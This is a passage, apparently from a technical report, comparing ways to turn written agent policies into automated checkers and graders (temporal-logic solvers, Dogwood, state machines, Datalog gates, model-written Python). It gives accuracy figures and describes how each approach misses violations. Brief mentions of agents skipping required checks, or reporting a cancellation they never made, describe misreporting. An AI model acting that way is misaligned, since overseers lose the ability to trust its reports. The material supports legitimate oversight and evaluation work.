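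The prompt gives the model the text of the rules, the vocabulary of the run, the permitted operators and forms, and the answer format. The model must draft rules without judging the run, using only names that appear in the prompt and leaving out event numbers, expected verdicts and labels. If it cannot connect a rule to the vocabulary, it must return "Unsupported". Ordinary software then parses each drafted rule and rejects any that are malformed or use unknown names.

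A solver called Z3 decides whether a run breaks the rule. It receives the recorded events as facts, and one condition for each event. For the refund of order 5902, the condition would be that an approval for 5902 came earlier. If the facts and conditions cannot all be true together, the run breaks the rule, and the smallest contradictory set of conditions identifies the event at fault. A simple loop over the events would reach the same verdict, because the facts of a finished run fix every value, so the solver is mainly useful here for locating the offending call.

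There is good reason to use code rather than a model for this last step, checking the run against the formula. Danso and colleagues gave models a formula and a run and asked whether the run satisfied the formula. With a short prompt, the models answered correctly for 56% of the satisfying runs and 59% of the violating ones. Writing the formula and the run as Python raised these figures to 78% and 81%, which is still poor for a task that a few lines of code do perfectly. These were mostly older models, and one of them answered every case correctly in the Python format.

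Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs, 72 of which violated a skill's rules. They compared it with a model judge that read the whole run and the documentation, and with two systems, AgentSpec and Progent, that check each tool call as the agent proposes it. They also tested VIGIL with parts removed. The counts for those two rows are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
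|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| VIGIL without structured forms | 65 | 10 |
| VIGIL without argument values | 46 | 13 |
| Model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The judge was also Claude Opus 4.6, so the same model caught many more violations when it wrote rules for a solver than when it gave the verdict itself, though it raised slightly fewer false alarms as a judge. This result conflicts with Mohammadi's, in which a step-checking judge caught more faults than fixed rules did. VIGIL's judge only returned a verdict with a short explanation, and a more demanding prompt might have narrowed the gap. On 629 runs from AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34.

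The choice of runs also favoured a program that reads records. The researchers kept a run as violating only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the record, and they discarded runs with ambiguous rules or missing evidence. A company's policy will contain many ambiguous rules, and many others that can't be checked because the record lacks the evidence.

Removing the argument values hurt far more than removing the forms. Without the values, VIGIL could detect that the agent had called a tool but not which file or object the call concerned, and it caught fewer violations than the judge. Without the structured forms, it missed four more violations and raised two more false alarms, a small difference on a set of this size. The model also tended to write broad bans on single actions where the documentation described a sequence of steps. For the shop, this suggests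 that tying the approval to the right order deserves more attention than the choice of template.

VIGIL's remaining false alarms came from the translation. One skill restricted *bulk* calendar changes, but the model left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. The rule passed every check of form and vocabulary, and the solver applied it correctly. The remaining missed violations came from gaps in the record. In one, the agent ran a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between the two steps, but both happened inside the script, so neither was recorded as a separate event.

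The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA, Cloudflare and Databricks. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. They reported no count of violations it missed in the other 172 runs.

### Grading two agents by one standard

VIGIL takes its vocabulary from the run it is about to check. This suits a guard that watches one agent, but it makes agents harder to compare.

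Suppose agent X pays a refund before verifying the customer, and agent Y pays one but never verifies anyone. Agent X's run contains the name verify_identity, so the model can draft the identity clause, and agent X fails. Agent Y's run doesn't contain that name, and the paper describes two ways of handling this. Under the rule language's definition, a name missing from the run matches nothing, so there is no earlier verification and agent Y correctly fails too. Under the prompt and the implementation, a clause that the model can't connect to the run is returned as "Unsupported". Agent Y's refund would then go unchecked, and the agent that skipped verification would get a better grade than the one that did it late. VIGIL missed only 3 of the 72 violations, so this can't have happened often in the test, but a grader's results should not depend on which reading the model follows.

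The model also writes new rules for each run. It might keep the word "bulk" for one agent and drop it for another, and the difference in their scores would then come from the translation. The 69 catches and 8 false alarms come from rules written after the model had seen each run's vocabulary, so these counts don't show how well a single set of rules written in advance would do on all 152 runs.

To grade both agents by one standard, the shop should take the vocabulary from its tool descriptions, translate the policy once, have a person review the formulas, and check both sets of runs against them. Li and colleagues suggest storing the drafted rules for each skill, though their aim is to save time, since drafting takes about 4.1 of the 4.4 seconds VIGIL needs per run. Stored rules drafted from a single run's vocabulary could still lack names that appear only in other runs.

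### Accuracy on single sentences

Most research on translation into temporal logic tests single sentences without any agent or run. Its accuracy figures depend on what counts as a correct answer. Exact string match counts a harmless difference in wording as an error, as Habib and colleagues found with their access rules. Logical equivalence is a fairer test because it accepts any formula that gives the same verdict as the reference on every possible run. VIGIL's figures count verdicts on particular runs, which is closest to what a grader needs, but the results depend on which runs are in the collection. For example, the formulas with strong and weak until would agree on every run in an archive where the agent always verifies the customer. They are not logically equivalent, because they would give different verdicts on a run where the customer only asks about opening hours and is never verified.

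Danso and colleagues measured how often language models produce a formula logically equivalent to a reference formula. They gave seven models 306 sentences from a benchmark of deliberately tricky cases and 141 from textbooks, along with the statements that each formula should use. They tested equivalence with a model checker, a program that can prove whether two formulas imply each other. Averaged over all models and prompts, only about half of the answers were well formed, and 24% were equivalent to the reference. The best combination of model and prompt reached 72% equivalence.

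That best result came from a prompt in which the model built the formula as Python objects, with one constructor for each operator, and ordinary software then converted them. The researchers note that the gain could come from the models' familiarity with Python or from the tighter structure. The Python prompt also gave the best results for formulas about the past, which the identity and approval clauses need. The strongest models reached about 70% on these.

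A smaller test used 56 security requirements, on subjects such as how long a login stays valid and when a user must authenticate again. These resemble a service policy more than the textbook sentences do. Claude 4.5 produced equivalent formulas in 38% to 59% of cases when the prompt supplied the statements, depending on the prompting method, and in 40% to 47% when the model had to find them itself. These percentages may overstate its accuracy because they exclude answers that the model checker could not compare. The figures for supplied statements appear to be based on 32 formulas, not 56. If so, the best method got 19 of the 56 right.

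The other models in the study included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The kinds of error are more likely to persist, because VIGIL's newer model also wrote rules that were well formed but wrong.

Forcing the model to follow a grammar would remove the malformed answers, which made up about half of the total in the main experiment. As with Habib and colleagues' access rules, it would do little to correct the meaning, because the grammar accepts "always" even where the sentence means "eventually". Another obstacle is grounding, or connecting a phrase in the sentence to something the system can observe. Elkoussy and Perez cite VLTL-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, as evidence that this problem persists.

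Many of the sentences in this field are commands for robots. In an example from Schön and colleagues, the command to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2 becomes F street_5 and G (not parking_lot_2). They also score translations by logical equivalence. On a new benchmark for a mining vehicle, their classifier made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model they trained on the same data.

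Results like this carry over only partly to service policies. A command tells the robot to do something, so a robot that does nothing fails. Most clauses of a service policy apply only if some event occurs, so an agent that does nothing usually complies. Strong until therefore often suits robot commands. Schön and colleagues use it for an instruction to stay out of a parking lot until reaching a house, where the robot is supposed to reach the house. In the identity clause, the same operator produces false rejections.

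The names are also easier to translate. A simple rule turns "Street 5" into street_5, but the words "a supervisor's approval" don't indicate a request_approval call with a particular result. The robot's formulas also need no variables, because a robot is either on street 5 or not. Both these formulas and those in Danso and colleagues' study use plain linear temporal logic, so a high score on them would not show that a model can match an approval to the right order.

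### Writing the constraints directly

Elkoussy and Perez avoid the translation from prose. In AgentLTL, users write rules directly in terms of the tools' names and arguments. A basic statement might be that the agent called the search tool with a particular query, and a rule might be G (search → F cite), which requires a citation to follow every search. Users can add their own true-or-false functions for checks that the language lacks. One rule in the paper requires every file name, identifier and number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. Such a rule might have caught some of the invented promises that Mohammadi's rules missed, if those promises contained file names, identifiers or numbers.

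The result is a score between 0 and 1. Each constraint has a weight, and the score is:

- 1 − (total weight of violated constraints ÷ total weight of all constraints)

If the clauses are weighted equally, the shop's violating run would score one third, because it satisfies only the email clause. Partial credit is useful in training, where the researchers use the score as a reward. It needs to be used carefully as a compliance grade, because an agent that pays an unverified customer still scores two thirds if it does everything else correctly.

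In the main experiments, a Python function carried out each task correctly, and the researchers derived the constraints from that run instead of writing them by hand. This works because every task followed a fixed procedure with a known correct sequence, but a service policy usually permits several sequences. Constraints derived from the shop's compliant run would fail an agent that requested approval before verifying the customer, although the policy allows that order.

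When the rules exist only as prose, writing constraints directly means that an engineer translates them instead of a model. The engineer knows the tools and can ask the policy's owner what a sentence means, but Danso and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts struggled to express requirements in temporal logic. Writing constraints directly makes the most sense for a few very important rules, and for new rules that the shop can write as both prose and constraints from the start.

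### Dogwood

AWS sells translation and enforcement together. It open-sourced its policy language, Dogwood, in 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood differs from Cedar mainly in its ability to look back at the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* lists the operators. "Formerly within" is the past operator with a time limit, "since within" means that a condition has held since some earlier event, and "count" and "sum" add up matching events.

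One rule in AWS's guide closely resembles the identity clause. An example bank allows a transfer only if the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the previous 15 minutes. The generated policy permits the transfer if a verify_identity call returned "verified" within that time and its account number matches the one in the current request. Matching the account numbers links the two events, as the variable *o* does in the approval formula. The guide advises policy writers to state what links the events, because "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three for each caller or three for each account.

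Dogwood also separates an attempt from its outcome. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* distinguishes three events for each action: a request, recorded when the system authorises the call; a response, recorded when the tool returns successfully; and an error. A rule that looked only for a verify_identity request would accept a failed verification, and one that looks for a response still has to test the returned value. The shop's email clause has the same ambiguity. If "after a refund" includes refund attempts that the payment system refused, the formula requires a confirmation email for money the customer never received.

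In Dogwood, "earlier" includes the current request, unlike the operator O in the table above. In AWS's example of a cooling-off period, a rule forbids a transfer if another transfer took place within the last minute. If the rule matches requests, each new transfer matches itself, so the policy blocks every transfer. Matching responses avoids this because the current call has not returned yet.

The extra operators can express readings of the approval clause that the plain formula cannot. If the $200 limit applies to the total refunded on an order, "sum" can add up the refunds, including the one the agent is requesting. Under the precedence template, a single approval for order 4411 covers any number of later refunds on that order. "Since" can limit an approval to one use. AWS's one-time version permits a transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. The shop's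 policy doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the total or whether an approval can be reused, so its owner needs to answer these questions too.

Other parts of the shop's policy translate less well. Every check of past events needs a time limit of at most 24 hours, and the identity clause doesn't give one, so someone has to choose it. The operators cover only past events, so Dogwood can't require an email after the final refund. At best, it could refuse the next refund in the session until the agent has sent the email for the previous one.

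Before relying on Dogwood policies, a team can run them in a mode that logs each decision without blocking anything, then compare those decisions with its own reading of the written policy. This matters because AWS gives examples for its translator but no accuracy figures, and it leaves the final review of each policy to the document's owner.

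## Translating procedures into state machines and rule sets

A formula specifies what must be true of a whole run, but many operating manuals describe procedures, with stages to complete and conditions to meet before using each tool. State machines and rule sets match the structure of these procedures more closely than formulas do.

### A machine for the identity clause

To check the identity clause, a program only has to track whether the agent has verified the customer yet as it reads a run. The state machine starts in the state *unverified*, and each event moves it to the state shown in the table. Like the "until" formulas above, it leaves out the customer numbers.

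| Current state | Successful identity check | Refund | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| unverified (start) | verified | violated | unverified |
| verified | verified | verified | verified |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

A call to verify_identity that returned "no match" belongs in the last column. No event leads out of *violated*, because verifying the customer afterwards does not undo an improper refund. The author must also mark which states are acceptable at the end of a run, which for this clause are *unverified* and *verified*.

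The next table shows the state after each event in the three example runs.

| Position | Compliant run | Violating run | Opening-hours run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | get_order: unverified | get_order: unverified | get_opening_hours: unverified |
| 1 | verify_identity: verified | request_approval: unverified | |
| 2 | request_approval: verified | issue_refund: violated | |
| 3 | issue_refund: verified | verify_identity: violated | |
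| 4 | send_email: verified | send_email: violated | |
| Verdict | pass | fail | pass |

The opening-hours run passes only because *unverified* is an accepting state. If *verified* were the only accepting state, the machine would be equivalent to the strong-until formula and would wrongly reject the same runs.

The email clause needs two states, *nothing owed* and *email owed*. A refund moves the machine to *email owed*, and a confirmation email moves it back. Only *nothing owed* is an accepting state, so a run that ends in *email owed* violates the clause. This machine needs no *violated* state, because the agent can still send the email until the run ends.

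### Compiling a formula or asking a model

A known algorithm turns any temporal formula for finished runs into a state machine that accepts exactly the runs satisfying the formula. One way to build the machine is to work out, after each event, what the rest of the run must still satisfy. For the weak-until version, "no refund until verified", nothing remains to satisfy after a successful identity check. After a refund with no earlier check, the run can no longer satisfy the formula. After any other event, the same formula applies to the rest of the run. Each distinct remaining requirement becomes a state, so this formula produces the states *verified*, *violated* and *unverified*. The number of states can grow very quickly for complicated formulas.

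*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that compiles each requirement into a machine. The machine can block calls while the agent works and grade recorded runs. Each requirement consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the grader reports a failed assumption and does not count the run against the agent.

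If the compiler is correct, a compiled machine has the same mistakes as the formula and no new ones. A model that writes the machine directly from prose can make further mistakes. It might add a transition from *violated* to *verified* for a late identity check, so that a run that broke the rule passes. It might omit the transition for verifying the same customer twice, which could crash the checker. Or it might treat the usual sequence as the only permitted one. A machine built from "look up the order, verify, get approval, refund, email" would wrongly fail an agent that paid a $50 refund without asking a supervisor.

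Ordinary software can find many of these faults. It can confirm that every state has a transition for every event and that nothing leads out of *violated*. It can also search for an accepted run that contains a refund. If it finds none, the checker will fail every agent that pays a refund. The authentication rule in NOMOS had a similar fault, since it blocked the tools that perform authentication.

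Software can also check whether two state machines agree on every possible run, which no method can do for every pair of Python programs. The software runs both machines side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. It would find that the strong-until and weak-until machines disagree on a run with neither a verification nor a refund. A team could therefore have a model write one machine from the prose, compile another from a separately written formula, and use the software to look for a run on which they differ. This comparison would not reveal a misreading that both machines share.

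### Approval for the right order

Plain states handle the approval clause poorly. If a conversation has two large orders, the machine has to distinguish four situations: the supervisor has approved neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Each further order doubles the number of situations, so ten orders need 1,024 states, plus *violated*. The author also can't name the states in advance, because the order numbers appear only in the run.

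One solution is to run a separate small state machine for each order number, with the states *unapproved*, *approved* and *violated*. On the violating run, the machine for order 5920 moves to *approved* at position 1 and stays there. The machine for order 5902 is still *unapproved* when the refund arrives at position 2, so it moves to *violated* and the run fails. Elkoussy and Perez's method of substituting every recorded value into a formula has the same effect.

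The alternative is to give the machine a variable. ContrAgent keeps named values and counters alongside its states, and a condition can require an argument of the current call to equal a stored value. The translator must also choose the right kind of memory. To track approvals, the checker needs a set of approved orders. If it stored only the latest order number, and a supervisor approved orders 4411 and 4412 before the agent refunded either, the second number would overwrite the first and the checker would wrongly fail the refund on 4411. Similarly, if the $200 limit applies to an order's total, the checker needs a separate running total for each order, because a single total would count two $150 refunds on different orders as $300 on one.

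Variables make the machine harder to analyse. A three-state machine can be in only three situations, but one that stores arbitrary order numbers can be in infinitely many, so the complete comparison described above works only with extra restrictions.

### The same procedure as code and as prose

Li and colleagues (a different group from the one behind VIGIL) wrote each procedure in SOPBench twice, as prose for the agent and as code in a parallel "program system", so the benchmark does not rely on a translator. The first section introduced SOPBench under its original name, AgentOrca. That original version covers five areas, including a bank, a library and a vehicle-licensing office, with 92 distinct constraints on 78 actions.

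Each action's constraints form one of four patterns, which the authors can also nest:

| Pattern | Example from the licensing office |
|---|---|
| Single | Renew a vehicle only if it has valid insurance |
| And | Book a driving test only if the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test |
| Or | Identify the user by password or by social security number |
| Chain | Renew insurance after checking first that the vehicle is registered, then that it is insured |

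Whoever writes the code must choose one of these patterns explicitly, so an "and" or "or" cannot drop out unnoticed.

A run passes if it meets three conditions. First, each action's constraints must have held when the agent took it, which the program system checks. Second, the final database must match the one the program system produces. Third, the agent must have made the checks that a graph shows are required before each action. This third test catches an agent that skips the checks but guesses correctly. In the published results, such violations were the most common kind of error.

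For the shop, the graph would link issue_refund to an identity check and, for refunds above $200, to an approval. The check and the approval would not be linked to each other, so the agent could complete them in either order.

Li and colleagues wrote the tools, the constraints, their descriptions and the checking code by hand, and used GPT-4o to write the test cases. For each action, they varied which constraints should hold and gave GPT-4o the constraints' descriptions, and it produced a matching customer request and starting database. They screened the results with a format checker, then ran each case to confirm that it had the expected outcome.

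That last step also tests the code indirectly. GPT-4o worked from the prose and the code determined the outcome, so a surprising result could mean that the prose and the code differed. But the step was meant to validate the test cases, and a researcher could easily attribute such a result to a faulty case and discard it. The arrangement shows that a procedure written as both prose and code makes a usable grader, but it provides no evidence about whether a model can write the code.

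### Rules in Datalog

Datalog is a logic language that applies rules to a list of facts to derive more facts. The violating run provides these facts, each beginning with the call's position. The list omits the email because the identity and approval clauses do not depend on it.

```
Lookup(0, 5902, 23).      Approved(1, 5920).
Refund(2, 5902, 340).     Verified(3, 23).
```

The identity clause takes two rules. The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

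```
VerifiedBefore(t) :- Refund(t, o, a), Lookup(i, o, c),
                     Verified(j, c), i < t, j < t.
Violation(t)      :- Refund(t, o, a), not VerifiedBefore(t).
```

The first rule derives VerifiedBefore(*t*) if there is a refund at position *t* on order *o*, an earlier lookup that connects *o* to customer *c*, and an earlier successful check of *c*. In this run, the lookup at position 0 connects order 5902 to customer 23, but the only check of customer 23 comes at position 3, after the refund at position 2. The first rule can't derive VerifiedBefore(2), so the second rule derives Violation(2). In the compliant run, the check comes at position 1 and the refund at position 3, so the rules derive no violation. The opening-hours run contains no Refund fact, so neither rule applies.

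The approval clause has the same structure:

```
ApprovedBefore(t) :- Refund(t, o, a), Approved(j, o), j < t.
Violation(t)      :- Refund(t, o, a), a > 200, not ApprovedBefore(t).
```

The variable *o* ties each approval to its order, however many orders the run contains. A plain Datalog program also always finishes, which is reassuring when a model has written it.

Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If the record contains no approvals, every refund over $200 counts as a violation, as happened with the stored AgentDojo runs. The effect of a misspelt name depends on where it appears. If the translator writes "Refunds" for "Refund", the rule never applies and every run passes. If it writes "Approval" for "Approved", no refund counts as approved and every refund over $200 fails.

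When the translator overlooks a clause, the effect depends on the program's default. A program that allows every action no rule prohibits will let violations through, while one that rejects every action no rule permits will block legitimate actions.

Palumbo and colleagues used a Datalog gate called FORGE, first circulated as PCAS, for the five airline translations described earlier. FORGE records which messages and results each event depended on, and its rules can follow these links back through any number of steps. In a demonstration, the gate blocks a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan has covered every recent edit, and a scan made before an edit does not count. A shop could use a similar rule to require fresh approval if the agent changes an order after a supervisor approves it.

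Another of FORGE's rules specifies whether an earlier approval still applies, which the refund policy leaves open. In a system of agents that study drug safety, the data-fetching agent needs a new approval for each session. When this rule wasn't enforced, the agents made 40 unapproved requests across 15 trials.

Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's policies cannot require a follow-up action, so FORGE, like Dogwood, cannot enforce the email clause. But a Datalog program that grades finished runs can flag as a violation any refund with no later email to the same customer.

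### FORGE's checks on a translation

Palumbo and colleagues set two criteria for a translated policy, coverage and faithfulness. Coverage means every relevant requirement in the prose appears in the rules. Faithfulness means the requirement behind each rule justifies what the rule does. The two-way list of requirements and rules described earlier tests coverage, and three further checks mainly test faithfulness.

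In the first, a model receives a rule and its clause number but not the original requirement, and describes in prose what the rule does. The pipeline then compares this description with the requirement. Hiding the requirement makes the model less likely to read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule.

The second check looks for wrong assumptions about the records. For example, a rule may search for the customer's messages under a label that the simulator uses for something else. The rule may then never apply, without producing an error message. The pipeline therefore derives its assumptions about the records from real runs and lists them for inspection.

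In the third check, the agent works through a set of practice tasks without enforcement. At each point where the gate would have made a decision, a model judge reads the written policy and the conversation and gives its own verdict. The pipeline revises the rules until their results match all of the judge's verdicts except those identified as errors.

None of these checks proves that the rules follow from the prose. The translator and the judge also use the same underlying model, and the researchers acknowledge that the two would not disagree if both misread the prose in the same way.

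All the translated policies passed the third check, including those that later blocked legitimate cancellations. Agents under the five translated policies completed 67 of 75 trials (89%), while agents under the researchers' hand-written policy completed all 15. Agents under five more translations, from an earlier version of the pipeline, averaged 85%. Only three of the ten translations matched the hand-written policy, and agents under the worst one completed barely half of their trials.

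The judge did not expose the main error, the demand for an insured reason, because the practice runs contained only three decisions about cancellations and the judge labeled all three violations. A rule that denied every cancellation would have matched those labels perfectly. To expose the error, the practice runs needed at least one legitimate cancellation on other grounds.

Describing the rules one at a time may not reveal such an error either, because each rule can match its requirement even when the rules combine wrongly.

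The hand-written policy is an imperfect standard. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers wrote their Datalog rules with help from Claude Code, a coding agent, and then reviewed them, so the comparison is probably more between unreviewed and reviewed rules than between machine and human writing. The airline policy requires the customer to confirm a change before the agent makes it, but the hand-written rule accepts any confirmation in the conversation's history, even one for a different reservation, which is the same missing-variable error as in the approval clause. Some of the translated policies instead required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation, which contributed to the wrongly blocked cancellations. The hand-written rules also omit the benchmark's limit of one tool call at a time.

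The completion rates are better evidence about false rejections than about false acceptances. The benchmark grades mainly the final database state and, for the airline, the facts the agent had to communicate, rather than compliance with the whole policy. Palumbo and colleagues checked 1,368 retail trials without the gate and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer; 13 of these received full marks. A gate that allowed every call could therefore do well whenever the agent reached the right result. To find out how well the translated rules would grade other agents, someone would have to run them on known violations and measure the rejection rate.

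### A generator, a critic and an analyser

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's prompt, its tool descriptions and the written policy into Cedar, the AWS language that evaluates each call separately. One model drafts the rules and revises them after a critic's review. On MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records, the policies covered "substantially more" of the written specification than earlier hand-coded enforcement. This is plausible because a model can work through a long document without tiring. But greater coverage doesn't show that the additional rules are correct, and a wrong rule in a grader can do more harm than a missing one.

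Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for software to translate a policy into logic and pass it to a solver. The solver can prove statements about every possible request, not just those in a test set. For the shop, it could prove that no rule permits a refund over $200 unless the request is marked as approved. It could also check a revised policy for unintended changes by trying to prove that it permits nothing the old one forbade, and find vacuous checks by proving that a rule can never apply.

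A proof still compares one formal statement with another. If a model misreads the approval clause as "over $2,000" and writes both the formal policy and the property to be proved based on that misreading, the solver will find that they agree. A person therefore has to read the property, which is usually much shorter than the formal policy.

The proof also covers only what the request contains. Cedar doesn't keep a record of earlier calls, so other software must check whether the agent obtained an approval for this order and add the result to the request. If that software ignores order numbers, it will mark the refund on order 5902 as approved because the violating run contains an approval for order 5920, and the proof will still hold.

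### What missing recall means

AgentSpec, one of the systems VIGIL's researchers used for comparison, has a simpler rule format. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, a rule combines a triggering event, conditions on the current situation and an action to enforce. A model only has to fill in these three parts. For the identity clause, the trigger would be a call to issue_refund, the condition that no identity check had succeeded, and the action to stop the call.

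In their 2025 paper on AgentSpec, Wang, Poskitt and Sun report results for rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for agents controlling robots. About 96% of the alarms these rules raised were correct (precision), and the rules caught about 71% of the real dangers (recall, which corresponds to the rejection rate).

Suppose a shop's rules did equally well on 1,000 runs, 300 of which broke the policy. They would catch 213 violations and raise about 9 false alarms. The other 778 runs would pass, but 87 of them (11%) would contain a violation.

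The violations that the rules miss would probably not be a random sample, because an absent rule or a narrow trigger lets the same kind of violation through every time. A recall of 71% could mean that the rules catch every violation of some clauses and none of others. An agent that broke only the unchecked clauses would then get a perfect score, so a team should measure recall separately for each clause.

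Low recall is also harder to notice than low precision, because a missed violation looks like any other pass. An engineer can open the run behind a false alarm and dispute the result, but finding a missed violation requires a collection of known violations or a person who rereads passing runs.

The figures for robots may not carry over to service policies. AgentSpec's counts in VIGIL's test give a recall of 47% and a precision of 74%. Many of the violations in that test depended on a sequence of steps, and AgentSpec's format is less suited to these because it is built around single events.

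### When to choose a machine or a rule set

A state machine is a good choice when the permitted actions depend on which of a few stages a case is in, such as whether a dispute is open or closed. The policy's owner can review a small transition table without knowing any logic, and software can compare it completely with another version. If a clause is already available as a reliable formula, compiling that formula into a state machine is safer than asking a language model to write one.

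Rule sets work better than state machines when a policy attaches many conditions to each tool or allows the same action on several alternative grounds. Each rule can be linked to its source sentence, and variables can match approvals to orders without extra states. The shop's identity and approval clauses fit this form well. A language with no memory of earlier calls, such as Cedar, suits limits on a single call, like a maximum refund.

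Formulas are usually clearer for deadlines and follow-up duties. Palumbo and colleagues note that Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so a rule such as "approved within the last 30 minutes" must track timestamps explicitly. Clauses that depend on business days, currency conversion or the wording of an email often need ordinary code, whatever form the rest of the policy takes.

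## Having a model write the checker in Python

Ordinary code can express the whole refund policy, including its awkward clauses. The function below checks the identity, approval and email clauses in one pass over the run. It applies the $200 limit to an order's total and accepts only approvals from the same conversation.

```python
def check(run):
    customer_of = {}     # order -> customer, from get_order
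    verified = set()     # customers who passed an identity check
    approved = set()     # orders a supervisor has approved
    refunded = {}        # order -> total refunded so far
    email_owed = set()   # customers awaiting a confirmation

    for call in run:
        tool, args, result = call["tool"], call["args"], call["result"]
        if tool == "get_order":
            customer_of[args["order"]] = result["customer"]
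        elif tool == "verify_identity" and result["status"] == "verified":
            verified.add(args["customer"])
        elif tool == "request_approval" and result["status"] == "approved":
            approved.add(args["order"])
        elif tool == "issue_refund" and result["status"] == "refunded":
            order = args["order"]
            customer = customer_of.get(order)
            refunded[order] = refunded.get(order, 0) + args["amount"]
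            if customer not in verified:
                return False                       # identity clause
            if refunded[order] > 200 and order not in approved:
                return False                       # approval clause
            email_owed.add(customer)
        elif tool == "send_email" and args["subject"] == "Refund confirmation":
            email_owed.discard(args["customer"])
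    return not email_owed                          # email clause
```

The function passes the compliant run and the opening-hours run. It fails the violating run at position 2 because the agent has not yet verified customer 23. Any engineer can follow the function without learning a formal logic. Python may also be easier for models to write, since Danso and colleagues got their best temporal formulas by having models build them as Python objects.

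### What code handles easily

A Python checker can keep a running total for each order in one line. To apply the limit to each refund instead, the shop would compare `args["amount"]` with 200. Plain temporal logic has no addition, so it can't express a limit on the total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists the "cumulative sum violation" among four ways a chain of agents can pass every individual check and still break the policy. Two unapproved $150 refunds on one order are a small example. Each is under $200, so a checker can only catch the violation by adding them together.

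Python can also check dates. If the shop accepted returns only within 30 days of delivery, or promised the email within two business days, the checker could count the days with Python's date library and, for business days, a list of holidays. Code can also query a saved copy of the fraud list, search an email for the amount refunded, or remove the "#" from an order number that one tool writes as "#4411" and another as "4411".

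### How the code goes wrong

Suppose the agent mistypes an order number and get_order returns the text "order not found" instead of a record. The expression result["customer"] then raises an error and the checker crashes, even if the agent went on to correct the number and do everything right. An error handler around the loop should report that the checker reached no valid decision, so that someone looks at the program. If the handler returned False instead, the crash would look like an ordinary "fail".

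Code can also depend on one output format. The function above recognises a confirmation email only if its subject is exactly "Refund confirmation", so an agent that uses the subject "Your refund is on its way" fails the email clause. Yin and colleagues found several such cases when they tested model-written checkers. For a task about cancelling a booking, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a checker that required the raw text of the agent's calls to be valid JSON, a common data format. The model had tested the checker only on calls that were already parsed, and the checker rejected all seven valid solutions. In a retail task, the same model's checker expected a structured record where the tool returned a bare user ID, and it rejected all nine valid solutions.

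An assumption is harder to spot inside a helper function, because the main function still reads like the policy. A line such as "if count_office_items(order) == 3" looks right, but in another of Yin and colleagues' retail tasks, the code that identified office items used a keyword list that lacked "Headphones". It counted two items instead of three, so the checker again rejected every valid solution. *PolicyGuard* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the airline rules published with FORGE, the Datalog gate. Those rules search the conversation for listed keywords, so they can miss a customer who agrees in other words.

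Unlike a plain Datalog program, a Python checker may also run forever. On one software-repair task, a checker written by Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 cases correctly and ran out of time on the other six.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these faults to the conditions under which a model writes a checker. The model explores a working environment and assumes that the checker will have access to the same things, but the checker runs later, on different evidence. The model also has no agents' attempts to test the checker on yet. The paper's system therefore begins its instructions to the model with a list of exactly what the checker will receive. If nothing on the list can show whether the agent met a requirement, the model must declare the requirement unchecked instead of inventing a test for it. If comparing the database before and after the run can show whether the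 agent met a requirement, the comparison overrides anything the agent wrote, because an agent can report a cancellation it never made.

The system then tests the finished program. If it crashes, or accepts a case known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to rewrite it. The test takes little compute and catches gross failures, but it would miss a checker that rejects every run.

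### ToolGuard: code that must pass generated tests

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe ToolGuard, a system from IBM Research. It takes a policy document, the tools' descriptions and the structure of the company's data, and writes a Python guard that runs just before each tool does. It works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the rules that apply to each tool and quotes the sentences behind them. It looks again for rules it missed, splits compound rules and merges duplicates. It sets aside any rule that the guard could not settle before the call, with an explanation.
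2. For each rule, the model writes examples of compliant and violating requests. For an airline's cancellation rules, a compliant example is a customer cancelling an economy booking made 18 hours ago. A violating one is a customer cancelling an uninsured economy booking after 36 hours. An expert can review and edit the rules and examples.
3. Ordinary software generates a skeleton of data types, tool signatures and empty guard functions, which came to more than 800 lines for the airline.
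4. A model turns each example into a test and makes up the answers that other tools would give. To test a booking for three passengers when only two seats are left, it has the flight lookup return two free seats.
5. A model writes a separate function for each rule. Software checks the types and runs the tests, and the model revises the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

A tool's guard runs all the functions for that tool and allows the tool call only if all of them succeed. The functions can read the call's arguments and the conversation so far, and they can use any tool that only looks up data. These lookups are convenient when the guard checks a live call but risky when it grades past runs. If the shop reran a guard over last month's conversations, the lookups would return today's orders unless someone had kept a copy of the old ones.

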